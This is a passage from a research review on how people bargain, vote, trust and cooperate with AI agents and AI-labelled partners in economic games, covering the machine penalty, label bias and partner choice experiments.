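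Recent language models can also fail to consider how other players are likely to respond. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups that had to agree unanimously on one of four plans. Two of the plans would have benefited everyone, but the proposer's favourite made one group worse off. Proposers reached an agreement that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games. When the screen also showed how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Voters accepted every offer that helped all three groups, and the losing group vetoed every other offer, so the votes were perfectly predictable. The proposers already had all the payoffs, but without the count they rarely used them to anticipate a veto.

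### Learning to vote strategically without gaining from it

Most players in the coalition games faced new partners in each game. In *Social Rankings in Human-Computer Committees*, Bitan, Gal and colleagues (2013) kept the same three players together for five rounds, which let them study how people adapt. They recruited 335 people online and formed committees of three people, two people and an agent, or one person and two agents.

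Each committee ranked four budget items: education, defence, health and transport. Every player had an assigned order of preference, which the others could see. In each round, all three submitted a ranking at the same time, and the software chose the overall ranking that disagreed with the votes on the fewest pairs of items. A player scored one point for each of the six pairs that the result placed in their preferred order.

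Players could gain by voting against their own preferences. In one version, the preferences were:

- **Player 1:** education, defence, health, transport
- **Player 2:** education, transport, defence, health
- **Player 3:** health, transport, defence, education

If everyone votes honestly, majorities prefer defence to health, health to transport, and transport to defence. No ranking can satisfy all three majorities, and the software's tie-break produces the ranking education, health, transport, defence. The players score 4, 4 and 3.

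Now suppose player 1 puts defence above education. Player 3 agrees, so defence beats education by two votes to one. The ranking with the fewest disagreements becomes defence, education, health, transport. Player 1 loses the point for education over defence but gains two by moving defence above health and transport. The scores are now 5, 3 and 2, so player 1 has gained one point and the others have lost two in total.

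People learned to vote in this way. Between the first two rounds and the last two, they cast fewer honest votes and more votes that would have been the best reply to the previous round. Their scores did not improve significantly. The combination of votes in a round was also hard to predict. In 80 rounds played by three people, 64 combinations appeared only once. Only 7 rounds, about as many as random voting would produce, were in equilibrium, meaning that no player could have gained by changing only their own vote.

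Bitan and colleagues compared people with two simple agents. One always voted honestly. The other assumed that everyone would repeat their last vote and chose the best reply. With the preferences above and two human partners, the average scores per round were:

| Type of player | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.56 | 3.69 | 1.28 |
| Best-reply agent | 4.87 | 4.04 | 2.78 |
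| Honest agent | 4.33 | 4.18 | 2.82 |

People scored an average of 3.2 points per round across the three roles, the honest agent 3.8 and the best-reply agent 3.9. Most of the agents' advantage therefore came from avoiding bad strategic votes, especially as player 3, who had few ways to gain by voting dishonestly. The three human scores add up to 9.5 points per round, while a committee that always voted honestly would have earned 11. As the worked example shows, one player's successful manipulation can lower the others' combined score by more than it raises that player's own. When several players try to manipulate the vote at once, each is also replying to votes that the others may be about to change.

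The best-reply agent had the same problem, since people did not reliably repeat their votes. But about 40% of human votes were either honest or the same as in the previous round, which was enough for the simple forecast to work. Bitan and colleagues found that the agent's scores did not differ significantly from those of a strategy that knew the other votes in advance.

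## How people choose and pay partners labelled as AI

In the largest of the coalition tests, people did not know which players were agents, so they could not seek out or avoid agents as partners. Two other experiments gave people that choice by labelling partners as AI. In one, these partners were really people. In the other, they were language models that behaved more generously than people did.

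### The same players under two labels

Godazgar and colleagues had 2,234 people in the United States play the 12-point bargaining game, in which any two of three players can settle the split. Each group kept the same members and labels (Human or AI) for all ten rounds. Of the 776 groups, 289 had one AI-labelled player and two Human-labelled players, and 306 had two AI-labelled players and one Human-labelled player. In the other 181, everyone had the same label.

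A point was worth £0.255 at the start of a 120-second round and £0.191 after 30 seconds. Two players who agreed on 6 points each at 30 seconds therefore earned 6 × £0.191 = £1.15 each for that round. The software paid each person for one round, drawn at random at the end, so every round was equally likely to count.

In mixed groups, AI-labelled players averaged £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 averaged by Human-labelled players. A model that allowed for the grouping of players estimated the gap at £0.150 (95% confidence interval £0.112 to £0.188). Speed explained almost none of the gap, since points were worth an average of £0.207 when AI-labelled players joined a deal and £0.209 when Human-labelled players did. AI-labelled players earned less because they received fewer points, 3.5 a round compared with 4.2.

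The difference appeared as early as the opening offers. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each label offered 3.33 points to the Human and 2.39 to the AI. AI-labelled players made similar offers, with 3.23 points to the Human and 2.58 to the AI. The gap was larger among proposers under 30 (0.86 points) than among those aged 50 or older (0.47).

Human-labelled proposers kept about 6.0 points for themselves when they faced two Human-labelled opponents, 6.3 when they faced one Human-labelled and one AI-labelled opponent, and 7.0 when they faced two AI-labelled opponents. In the mixed groups, they offered the AI-labelled opponent about 0.6 points less than they offered an opponent in an all-Human group. They kept half of the difference and gave the other half to the Human-labelled opponent.

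People may make these offers because they believe an AI will settle for less, or because they aren't concerned about treating it unfairly. Godazgar and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both lead to the same offer.

### Exclusion and worse terms

A player can lose out by missing the agreement or by getting less within it. In mixed groups, AI-labelled players joined the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds and Human-labelled players in 88.2%. In the rounds when they joined, they earned £0.873 and £0.996 on average. If *p* is the share of rounds in which a player joins the agreement and *m* is the mean payoff in those rounds, the average payoff per round is *pm*. The gap between Human-labelled (*H*) and AI-labelled (*A*) players then splits into two parts:

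$$p_Hm_H-p_Am_A=\underbrace{(p_H-p_A)\,\frac{m_H+m_A}{2}}_{\text{exclusion}}+\underbrace{(m_H-m_A)\,\frac{p_H+p_A}{2}}_{\text{worse terms}}$$

Exclusion accounts for £0.044 (0.047 × £0.935) of the £0.150 gap, or 29%, and worse terms account for £0.106 (£0.123 × 0.859), or 71%.

This breakdown describes the gap but doesn't identify two separate causes, because the same poor offer can count in either part. Suppose two players settle on a split that gives a third player, labelled as AI, 2 points. If that player joins, the loss counts as worse terms. If the player holds out and the deal goes through anyway, the player earns nothing, the loss counts as exclusion, and the 2 points go to nobody. Mixed groups collected only about 11.5 of the 12 points on average, so some pairs must have settled on splits like this.

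The payoff from joining also depends on how many players share the points. Members of a pair earn more than members of a three-player deal, and pairs made up a slightly smaller share of the AI-labelled players' agreements. Judging by the reported rates, though, the smaller share of pairs explains only about £0.01 of the £0.123 difference, so most of it comes from worse splits.

Players also showed some preference for Human-labelled partners. When Human-labelled players faced one opponent of each label, 62.9% of their two-player deals were with the Human-labelled opponent. For AI-labelled players in the same position, the figure was 52.8%, which is compatible with an even split. Players who paired with an AI-labelled opponent kept slightly more points than those who paired with a Human-labelled one (5.37 versus 5.26), but the difference was not significant in a two-sided test.

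Exclusion mattered more in the earlier gender experiment with the same bargaining structure, partly because groups in that experiment left someone out more often. *An Experiment on Gender Representation in Majoritarian Bargaining* reports that in groups of two men and one woman, pairs made up 84% of agreements at one university and 74% at another. In groups of two Human-labelled players and one AI-labelled player, pairs made up 41%.

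Partner choice was about equally biased in the two experiments. If partners were chosen at random, the player in the minority would be in two-thirds of the pairs. The woman was in 58–59% of them and the AI-labelled player in about 54%. When all three players shared, the woman received 29% of the money at one university and 32% at the other, and the AI-labelled player received about 29%. The women's shares were not reliably below a third, but there were few three-player deals. If groups in the gender experiment had made more of these deals, smaller shares in them might have accounted for more of the women's loss too.

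Women who paired with men took about half of the money, whereas Human-labelled players earned about £0.07 more in their pairs than AI-labelled players did in theirs.

Three-player deals may have been so common in the label experiment because people kept the same partners. Someone who left a player out in one round had to bargain with that player again in the next, and three-player deals became more common as the rounds went on. In the gender experiment, which formed new groups in each of its 12 rounds, pairs became more common with experience.

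### Why unanimous deals were unequal

When all three players agreed, Human-labelled players still earned an estimated £0.117 more than AI-labelled players. People may agree to this because the third player to join has little power over a split that the other two can make final alone. A third player offered 2 points can take them, try to lure one of the others away, or get nothing. On average, the third player joined 4.8 seconds into the ten-second wait.

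Players who moved to the final split first received about 1.0 points more than those who moved second and about 2.6 more than those who moved last. A deal with exactly these differences would give the three players 5.2, 4.2 and 2.6 points.

Order of arrival does not explain the gap in points between AI-labelled and Human-labelled players. AI-labelled players were not clearly more likely to join last, and they received 0.55 fewer points than Human-labelled players who arrived in the same position. Counting only how often AI-labelled players take part in agreements would therefore miss much of their disadvantage.

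### One AI-labelled player against two Humans

The gap was almost twice as large in groups with a Human majority:

| Group | Human-labelled players, mean per round | AI-labelled players, mean per round | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Human | £0.805 | – | – |
| Two Human, one AI | £0.882 | £0.659 | £0.223 |
| One Human, two AI | £0.873 | £0.756 | £0.117 |
| Three AI | – | £0.768 | – |

In both kinds of mixed group, each Human-labelled player earned about 7 or 8 pence more than the group's average. In groups with two Human-labelled players, the single AI-labelled player earned 15 pence less than the average. In groups with one Human-labelled player, the two AI-labelled players each earned 4 pence less. This difference could mean that people treat an AI more harshly when they outnumber it, but it may simply reflect that a single AI-labelled player bore the cost of two players' gains, while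 in the other groups two shared the cost of one player's gain.

To isolate the effect of a player's own label, Godazgar and colleagues also compared players who faced the same combination of opponents. The Human label was worth £0.147 a round against two Human opponents, £0.121 against one Human and one AI, and £0.100 against two AI opponents. These estimates fall in the expected order but do not differ reliably. The Human majority therefore clearly widens the gap within a group, but it is uncertain whether that majority makes the AI label itself more costly. Neither analysis was preregistered.

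### Does it help if the AI acts for a person?

The researchers told half of the groups that the game might include AI agents trained on human play, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. Since people sometimes treat an AI better when a person benefits from its earnings, the researchers expected a smaller gap with delegation. The gap was £0.148 with delegation and £0.160 without it.

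After adjustment, the delegation story changed the gap by an estimated £0.007, with a 95% interval from a reduction of £0.084 to an increase of £0.069. The story could therefore have cut the gap by about half or increased it by nearly half.

Godazgar and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They set the limit at 0.2 standard deviations of players' average payoffs, or £0.071 in either direction. The 90% interval reached £0.072 on one side, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.051). If they had used the standard deviation of single-round payoffs, which is larger, the limit would have been £0.118 and the test would have passed easily. The evidence is too weak to show either that acting for a person helps or that it makes no difference.

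### Ten rounds without a clear change

The gap between the labels showed no clear trend over the ten rounds. It fell by an estimated £0.004 a round, with an interval from a fall of £0.012 to a rise of £0.004. Over the nine steps from the first round to the last, that interval amounts to a change between a fall of £0.11 and a rise of £0.04. The data are consistent with the gap halving during the game or staying the same.

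The average may also combine opposite trends. Among Human-labelled proposers, the premium for Human opponents in opening offers grew by 0.054 points a round, or about half a point over the game. Among AI-labelled proposers, it appeared to shrink by 0.026 points a round, although this could be chance (*p* = 0.12). AI-labelled players also became less likely to be paired with the Human opponent. Because players did not know their own labels, any real difference in these trends must come from the opponents they faced or how those opponents treated them.

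People who left the experiment early are missing from the results, and the paper does not report how many of them had each label. If players who received poor offers were more likely to leave, the remaining groups would give a distorted picture of the gap and how it developed.

### Choosing between people and language models

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied bots that really did behave differently from people. Their three experiments had 975 participants and used a version of the trust game, in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some of it back. Each round had one "selector" and two "candidates":

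1. The selector starts with 10 points and sends the same question to both candidates.
2. Both candidates reply, and all three players see the replies.
3. The selector gives the 10 points to one candidate or keeps them. Points given to a candidate triple to 30.
4. Meanwhile, each candidate decides how many of the 30 points to return if chosen.
5. The selector predicts what each candidate will return, and then all three players see the decisions.

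Each mixed group had five human selectors, five human candidates and five bot candidates run by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The software matched players at random each round, and nobody could recognise a candidate from an earlier round. Selectors could therefore learn how candidates of a certain kind tended to behave, but not whether a particular candidate was reliable. The bots received the rules and a short personality description, but no advice on strategy and no information about earlier rounds.

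In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4. Selectors could keep 10 points by choosing nobody, so choosing a bot gained them about 9 points on average and choosing a person only about 1. The bots also kept their promises more reliably than the human candidates. Five other language models behaved similarly when given the same instructions, although one small model was no more generous than people.

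### Hidden generosity went largely unrewarded

Participants in the first experiment did not know whether their group contained bots. Selectors chose bots in 41% of rounds and people in 45%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reply length was a good clue to which candidates were bots, because bots' replies averaged 120 characters and people's averaged 48. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds where one was available. In the second half of the game, selectors picked a bot in 63% of those rounds. A selector who always invested and chose randomly between the two candidates would have picked one in about 64%.

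Selectors expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people, so they underestimated the bots by more than 5 points and overestimated the people by more than 1. Jiang and colleagues explain this with a learning model in which each experience can change beliefs about both kinds of candidate. Write *B*ₕ for the return a selector expects from people and *B*_b for the return expected from bots. If the selector chooses a person who returns *R*, the beliefs become

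$$B_h' = B_h+\alpha_{hh}(R-B_h),\qquad B_b' = B_b+\alpha_{hb}(R-B_h).$$

The learning rate *α*ₕₕ measures how strongly the surprise changes beliefs about people, and *α*ₕ_b measures how strongly it also changes beliefs about bots. Two similar equations apply when the selector chooses a bot.

Suppose a selector expects 12 points from everyone and has learning rates of 0.25. A bot returns 20 points, and then a person returns 10. If each surprise affects both beliefs equally, both rise to 14 and then fall to 13. Without spillover, the selector ends up expecting 14 from bots and 11.5 from people. When the bots' identity was hidden, the fitted model showed substantial spillover, so generous returns from bots also raised selectors' expectations of people, and selfish returns from people also lowered their expectations of bots.

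*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) also reports that members of groups with two people and one AI could not reliably identify the AI, although statistical models using the same cues were almost always right. Participants often mistook the AI for a person and competent people for AI. Suspicion alone did not help selectors in the first partner-choice experiment either. After that experiment, 83% of participants in mixed groups believed that at least one player had been a bot, but so did 55% of those in groups without bots.

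### Disclosed bots started behind and moved ahead

In the second experiment, everyone knew that some candidates might be bots. Half of the groups saw an icon that identified each candidate as a person or a bot. Selectors without the icons again chose people and bots about equally often, while those with the icons favoured people at first and bots later. The third experiment repeated both conditions with 18 rounds instead of 10.

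| Condition | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a person | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, hidden | All 9 analysed | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Second experiment, disclosed | First 2 | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Second experiment, disclosed | Last 5 | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Third experiment, hidden | Last 9 | 50% | 41% | 9% |

Low expectations of bots do not explain the early preference for people. In the first two rounds, selectors expected 13.7 points from disclosed bots and 12.1 from people. By the last round, they expected 18.2 from bots and 13.4 from people, according to *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two experiments. Disclosure also brought selectors closer to the highest payoff available, which they missed by an average of 2.7 points a round, compared with 3.9 when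 the bots were hidden.

Even at the end, selectors often did not choose a bot when one was available. With five bots among ten candidates, random matching offers at least one bot in about 78% of rounds, but selectors chose a bot in 54%.

Hidden bots moved ahead of people in the third experiment, so the finding that they gained nothing from their generosity holds only for the shorter games. Their lead had a different cause from that of the disclosed bots, because selectors who gave up on human candidates mostly switched to keeping their points when bots were hidden, but switched to bots under disclosure.

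Competition from the bots did not make people more generous. In the second experiment, human candidates in the disclosed condition returned less as the game went on, which made up for being chosen less often. Over 18 rounds, returning less was no longer enough to make up for this, and their payoffs fell. Jiang and colleagues point out that a single candidate had little reason to be more generous. Because selectors could not recognise individuals, a generous candidate gave up some of their own payoff to improve the reputation of all the human candidates.

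### Why the two experiments developed differently

In the bargaining experiment, the disadvantage of the AI label showed no clear change over ten rounds, but in the disclosed condition of the partner-choice experiments it became an advantage within ten rounds. This may be because the label helped people predict a partner's behaviour only in the partner-choice experiments. The disclosed bots returned about 7 points more than human candidates, so people could soon use the icon to find partners who would return more. In the bargaining game, the AI-labelled players were people given the label at random, so choosing or avoiding them had no such benefit.

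On this account, the original bias against AI need not have weakened in either experiment, and a rough calculation for the first partner-choice experiment is consistent with this. Each additional point that selectors expected from one candidate multiplied the odds of choosing that candidate over the other by about 1.4. By that measure, the early preference for people over disclosed bots was equivalent to expecting 3.7 more points from a person. By the last round, selectors expected 4.8 more points from bots than from people, enough to outweigh that bias. If the bias had stayed the same, bots would have received about 55% of investments late in the game, compared with the 58% they actually received.

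The calculation uses a coefficient from the hidden condition and averages over selectors who differed widely, so it can't rule out that the bias weakened. But it shows that the reversal is poor evidence that people had become comfortable with AI partners, because they may have disliked choosing a bot as much as before and done it for the money.

The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to learning. Bargainers had the same two opponents throughout, whereas selectors met new candidates every round. Candidates could talk to selectors, while bargainers could communicate only through their proposals. A selector who avoided a generous bot lost money, but a bargainer who offered an AI-labelled opponent less could keep some of the difference. Experience should therefore discourage bias against partners labelled as AI among selectors, but may reinforce it among bargainers.

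People may also learn differently from an AI's conduct than from a person's. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) had adults play repeated trust games with assigned partners. They trusted AI and people about equally at first, but later invested more in the AI. They were also slower to lower their expectations after an AI let them down than after a person did. If that is generally true, people could come to favour a partner labelled as AI over time, even if it is no more generous than a person.

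None of these experiments tests the learning explanation directly. Jiang and colleagues varied disclosure but always used generous bots, and Godazgar and colleagues varied the label but always used people. A direct test would vary the relationship between label and conduct within one game. All the candidates would be programs, and the researchers would set both their labels and their returns. There would be three kinds of group:

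- **AI more generous:** AI-labelled candidates return 19 points on average and Human-labelled candidates 12.
- **No difference:** both return 12.
- **AI less generous:** AI-labelled candidates return 5 and Human-labelled candidates 12.

The messages would have to be equally long and persuasive under both labels, so that selectors could learn only from the returns. If selectors learn from real differences in conduct, they should choose AI-labelled candidates more often over time in the first kind of group and less often in the third. In the second, their early preference for people should last. If it faded there too, familiarity with the label would be a better explanation than learning from conduct. If people are slow to learn from an AI's failures, selectors should take longer to learn to avoid AI-labelled candidates in the third kind of group than to learn to choose them in the first.

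Mutzner and colleagues have already combined labels and strategies in this way for a bot, but in fixed groups where nobody could choose a partner. A version with partner choice would need more groups than the existing experiments had. The second and third experiments had 15 groups per condition, and their selection rates had standard errors of about 3 or 4 percentage points. The error roughly doubles, to about 7 points, when researchers compare how much those rates change over time in two kinds of group. With 15 groups of each kind, they could expect to detect only differences of about 20 points or more. With 60 of each kind, they could detect differences of about 10 points.

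## How people cooperate with machines in pairs and fixed groups

Selectors in the partner-choice experiments could reject a candidate they distrusted. In most experiments on cooperation with machines, the experimenters assign the partner or group, and people can decide only how well to treat it.

### Two games with a temptation

*Playing Against the Machine* uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players earn 30 points each if both cooperate and 17 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 37 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whether or not the partner cooperates.

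Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, so a player could always expect four more rounds. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. Defecting gains the player 7 points immediately but loses 13 in each later round, or 52 on average.

Let *p* be the chance of meeting such a partner, and suppose that any other partner always defects. A player who cooperates until the partner defects expects 150*p* + 68(1 − *p*) points, and one who always defects expects 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*). Cooperation has the higher expected score if *p* is above 17/62, or about 27%.

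In a public goods game, players are tempted to benefit from the group's contributions without contributing themselves. In the four-player game of Mutzner and colleagues, contributions grow by half and are then split equally. If all four players contribute their full 100 tokens, each ends the round with 150. If one contributes nothing and the others still contribute 100, all four receive 112.5, and the free-rider also keeps the original 100. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 100.

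### A penalty that outlasted fifty rounds

Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff named the machine penalty in a 2024 review, but a 1996 experiment had already found evidence of it when people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person. The best-known later test is the 2019 disclosure experiment that Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues report in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*.

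In that experiment, 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner. The bots used S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional defections and punishes long runs of them. Averaged over both labels, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with other people. Telling people that a bot was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which more than cancelled the bots' advantage over human partners.

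Labelling a partner as a bot made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people were less likely to cooperate with a partner labelled as a bot, regardless of how it had played so far, and this bias persisted. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that players did better when they treated the bot like a human, but this had no effect.

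The bots' adjustments may have helped sustain the gap. S++ has a target payoff, which starts at the value of mutual cooperation and falls when the partner defects. A lower target makes the algorithm less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. People defected more against disclosed bots, so those bots' targets fell further. A person's slight reluctance to cooperate early on could therefore make the bot less cooperative, which would give the person a reason to stay reluctant.

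In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), 945 people in the United States and Japan played 20 rounds against a program that defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. The experimenters described the program as either a person or a machine and gave it a face typical of one of the two countries. When the face was typical of the other country, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with a partner described as a person and 34% with one described as a machine. When it was typical of their own country, the label made no significant difference. The gap also closed when a partner with a face typical of the other country showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant.

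These effects were similar in both countries. But Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found a penalty only among Americans. They compared 600 people in Japan with 604 from an earlier American experiment, who each played a single game. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with people, and felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. The two studies differ in many ways, including the number of rounds, so nationality alone doesn't predict who will show a penalty.

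### One machine in the group, or three

Mutzner and colleagues found that people's contributions fell in much the same way whether or not the fourth member of their group was labelled an AI, from about 40–50 tokens in the first round to 30–40 in the tenth. They had expected people to contribute less under the AI label. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% interval from 3.75 tokens lower under the AI label to 2.95 higher. The researchers had set a limit of 5 tokens either way for a negligible effect, and the interval lies within it, although they had not preregistered the test.

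The test treats the 236 participants as independent, although they played in groups of three. A correlation of 0.3 between group members' average contributions would widen the interval to about −4.7 to 3.9, which is still within the limit. The result would fail the test only if the correlation exceeded about 0.4. So the data rule out a large label effect in this setting, but by a smaller margin than the paper suggests.

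The bot's strategy also mattered little. Groups with a bot that always gave everything contributed slightly more than the rest, but groups with a free-riding bot contributed more than groups with a bot that matched the average. Participants saw only the group's total after each round, so they could not tell how much each member had given. Mutzner and colleagues think the label had no effect because people could respond only to the group as a whole.

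Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) varied exactly this in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Every player was human, but the experimenters told some groups that each member's three partners were machines. The gap is how much more people contributed when they thought their partners were human:

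| What players could see and do | Gap in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and pay to reward players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and pay to punish players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and do both | −1.5 to 2.3 |

The penalty appeared even when players saw only the total, so hiding individual contributions is not enough to prevent it. The number of machines may matter more. In some of Makovi and colleagues' groups, participants saw only the total and believed that only one or two of their partners were machines. These groups contributed as much as groups that believed everyone was human. Mutzner and colleagues also found no penalty in groups with one supposed machine.

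Rewards alone or punishments alone raised contributions whether people thought they were playing with humans or machines, but did not close the gap between the two. Having both tools instead of one raised contributions by 1.8 tokens with supposed machines and lowered them by 1.0 with supposed humans, although the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, it accounts for more than a third of the change in the gap.

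Makovi and colleagues offer an explanation based on how people reacted to rewards. Players who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing whether a smaller contribution would still earn rewards. They stopped when their partners could also punish them. Players used only 2–4% of their opportunities to punish, so the threat may have been enough to deter them. The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the data and did not design the experiment to test it.

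### Fair agents did better than generous ones

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) varied how the machine behaved. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. Before each decision, the two players exchanged two messages each. Some participants had human partners, and the others played with agents run by GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

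The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. Selfish agents tried to get the most points for themselves, and cooperative agents tried to get the best joint result. Fair agents considered both, but gave slightly more weight to their own interest. The researchers didn't tell any agent when to cooperate or whether to keep its promises.

In the half of the conditions where participants knew whether their partners were humans or machines, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as with people. The difference of 0.11 standard deviations could easily be chance, though with about 144 people in each condition, cooperation with fair agents could still have been lower by up to about a third of a standard deviation. Participants cooperated less with cooperative agents, by 0.52 standard deviations, and with selfish agents, by 0.97. The main results were the same when participants knew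 only that their partners might be machines.

Part of the machine penalty remained even with fair agents. People agreed to cooperate with them more often than with other people but also broke those agreements more often, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Participants expected others to cooperate more in the fair-agent condition than in the human one, but did not cooperate more themselves.

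Cooperative agents almost always cooperated and kept their promises, while fair agents sometimes broke theirs, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the data from all three personas and found that people cooperated most with agents that broke promises occasionally. If the published coefficients apply to frequencies between 0 and 1, cooperation peaks when an agent breaks about 18% of its promises, but it is at most 6 percentage points higher there than with an agent that never breaks one. The curve also shows only a correlation, and the personas differed in what they wrote as well as in how often they defected.

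It is unclear why an occasional defection would help. Participants have a new partner in every round, so defecting earns more against any agent, and a participant who exploits one will not meet it again. Wang and colleagues suggest that people follow a norm of cooperating with partners who would stop cooperating if others took advantage of them. Alternatively, participants may have thought the machines shared information, so that exploiting one would affect how the next one treated them. The experiment did not record what participants expected their partner to do in each round, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

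### What one conversation changed

*Playing Against the Machine* reports an experiment in which partners stayed together long enough to retaliate. The 234 participants in Britain each played seven games totalling 30 rounds. Most knowingly played with GPT-5.2, a much newer language model. The model kept no memory from one game to the next.

| Partner and chat | People | Both players cooperated | The participant cooperated |
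|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 45.3% | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 81.2% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 83.2% | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 69.0% | 76% |

A single chat before play raised cooperation almost as much as chatting in every round. The AI's behavior cannot explain the effect of chat, because the AI cooperated in the opening round of at least 98% of games even without it. Participants without chat cooperated in only 58% of opening rounds, and the researchers estimate that about 40% of these participants followed a strategy of always defecting.

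This strategy failed to exploit the AI. The model mostly copied its partner's previous move, so a person who always defected could expect about 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later one, or 105 over five rounds, the expected length of a game. Steady cooperation would have earned 150. Some participants seem to have discovered this, because without chat, mutual cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. The advantage of one chat over none shrank from 45 to 30 percentage points over the same period. People who chatted may therefore have learned at the start what others had to learn by playing.

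The researchers ran the two AI conditions with chat mainly at Lancaster and the other two conditions at Birmingham, because they had run out of participants at Lancaster. Differences between the two groups of students could therefore affect the comparisons of chat with no chat and of AI with human partners. They are unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between chat and no chat, especially as the Birmingham students who chatted with each other cooperated in 76% of rounds. They could more easily explain the 8-point advantage of AI over human partners, which was of borderline significance (*p* = 0.051) and fell to 3 points in the last three games.

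The AI's advantage looks larger in the figures for mutual cooperation, at 14 points, because those figures also count the partner's decisions. If an AI defects less than a human partner does, a person who cooperates equally with both will reach mutual cooperation more often with the AI.

The researchers also conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with AI. With chat in every round, they estimate that 40% of people played tit for tat, which means copying the partner's last move, with a human partner and none did with the AI. The estimated share who always cooperated was 15% with human partners and 40% with the AI. But the two strategies produce the same moves until somebody defects. Only about 16% of rounds in the AI games with chat came after a defection, so there was little evidence of how people would have responded if the AI had defected.

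Players who had said they would cooperate if their partner did kept their word in 94–98% of the cases where the partner cooperated, but players carried out threats to punish a defection only half of the time. The paper attributes this difference to the participants, but its count combines messages from people and from the AI. When chat was available in every round, people made only about 14 of roughly 560 threats, so nearly all the threats that were not carried out came from the AI. The AI may have held back because another chat gave people a chance to repair the damage before it retaliated.

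### Who receives the machine's earnings

A player who cooperates with another person gives up points so that the other person can earn money. When the other player is a machine, it is often unclear whether anyone receives that money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings.

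They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people, of whom 899 made decisions. Some of these people repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a passive partner. Others made the same kind of choice after the partner had made a kind or an unkind move. The experimenters varied who received the partner's money:

| Recipient of the partner's money | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| A human partner | 29.9% |
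| An uninvolved person, through a machine | 24.3% |
| The programmer, through a machine | 23.5% |
| The machine | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |
| Participants not told | 14.5% |

People who were ahead would give up about 53p to raise a human partner's payoff by £1, and about 31p if the money reached a person through a machine. If no person benefited, they would give up almost nothing, and they stopped returning kindness.

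When participants were not told where the machine's money went, they behaved much as they did when the machine kept it. Afterwards, 42% said they thought nobody had received the money, compared with only 18% of people who had read the same instructions without playing. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players preferred to believe the money disappeared because this belief made selfish choices easier to justify. Some of the penalty in earlier experiments may therefore reflect beliefs about the money rather than a dislike of machines as partners.

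### Which explanations did the experiments test?

Several differences between these studies could explain why some found a penalty and others did not. For most of them, an experiment has varied something close to the proposed cause, but not in the setting where the explanation is needed:

| Possible cause | What experimenters varied | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Visible individual conduct | Makovi and colleagues showed or hid contributions when all partners were supposed machines | Whether visibility matters with only one machine in the group |
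| Punishment of exploitation | Makovi and colleagues let players punish; Wang and colleagues varied the agent's whole persona | Whether an agent's retaliation alone raises cooperation |
| Communication | *Playing Against the Machine* compared chat with no chat for AI partners | Whether chat helps more with a machine than with a person |
| A human beneficiary | von Schenk and colleagues varied the recipient in games about sharing and returning kindness | Whether the recipient matters in a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game |

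Communication alone does not ensure that people cooperate with machines as much as with other people, because all of Wang and colleagues' participants could talk to their partners and still cooperated less with two of the three agents. The chat experiment shows that chat raises cooperation with an AI, and that people who can chat do not clearly cooperate less with an AI than with a person. It does not show that chat removes a difference that would exist without it, because it had no condition in which people played each other without chat.

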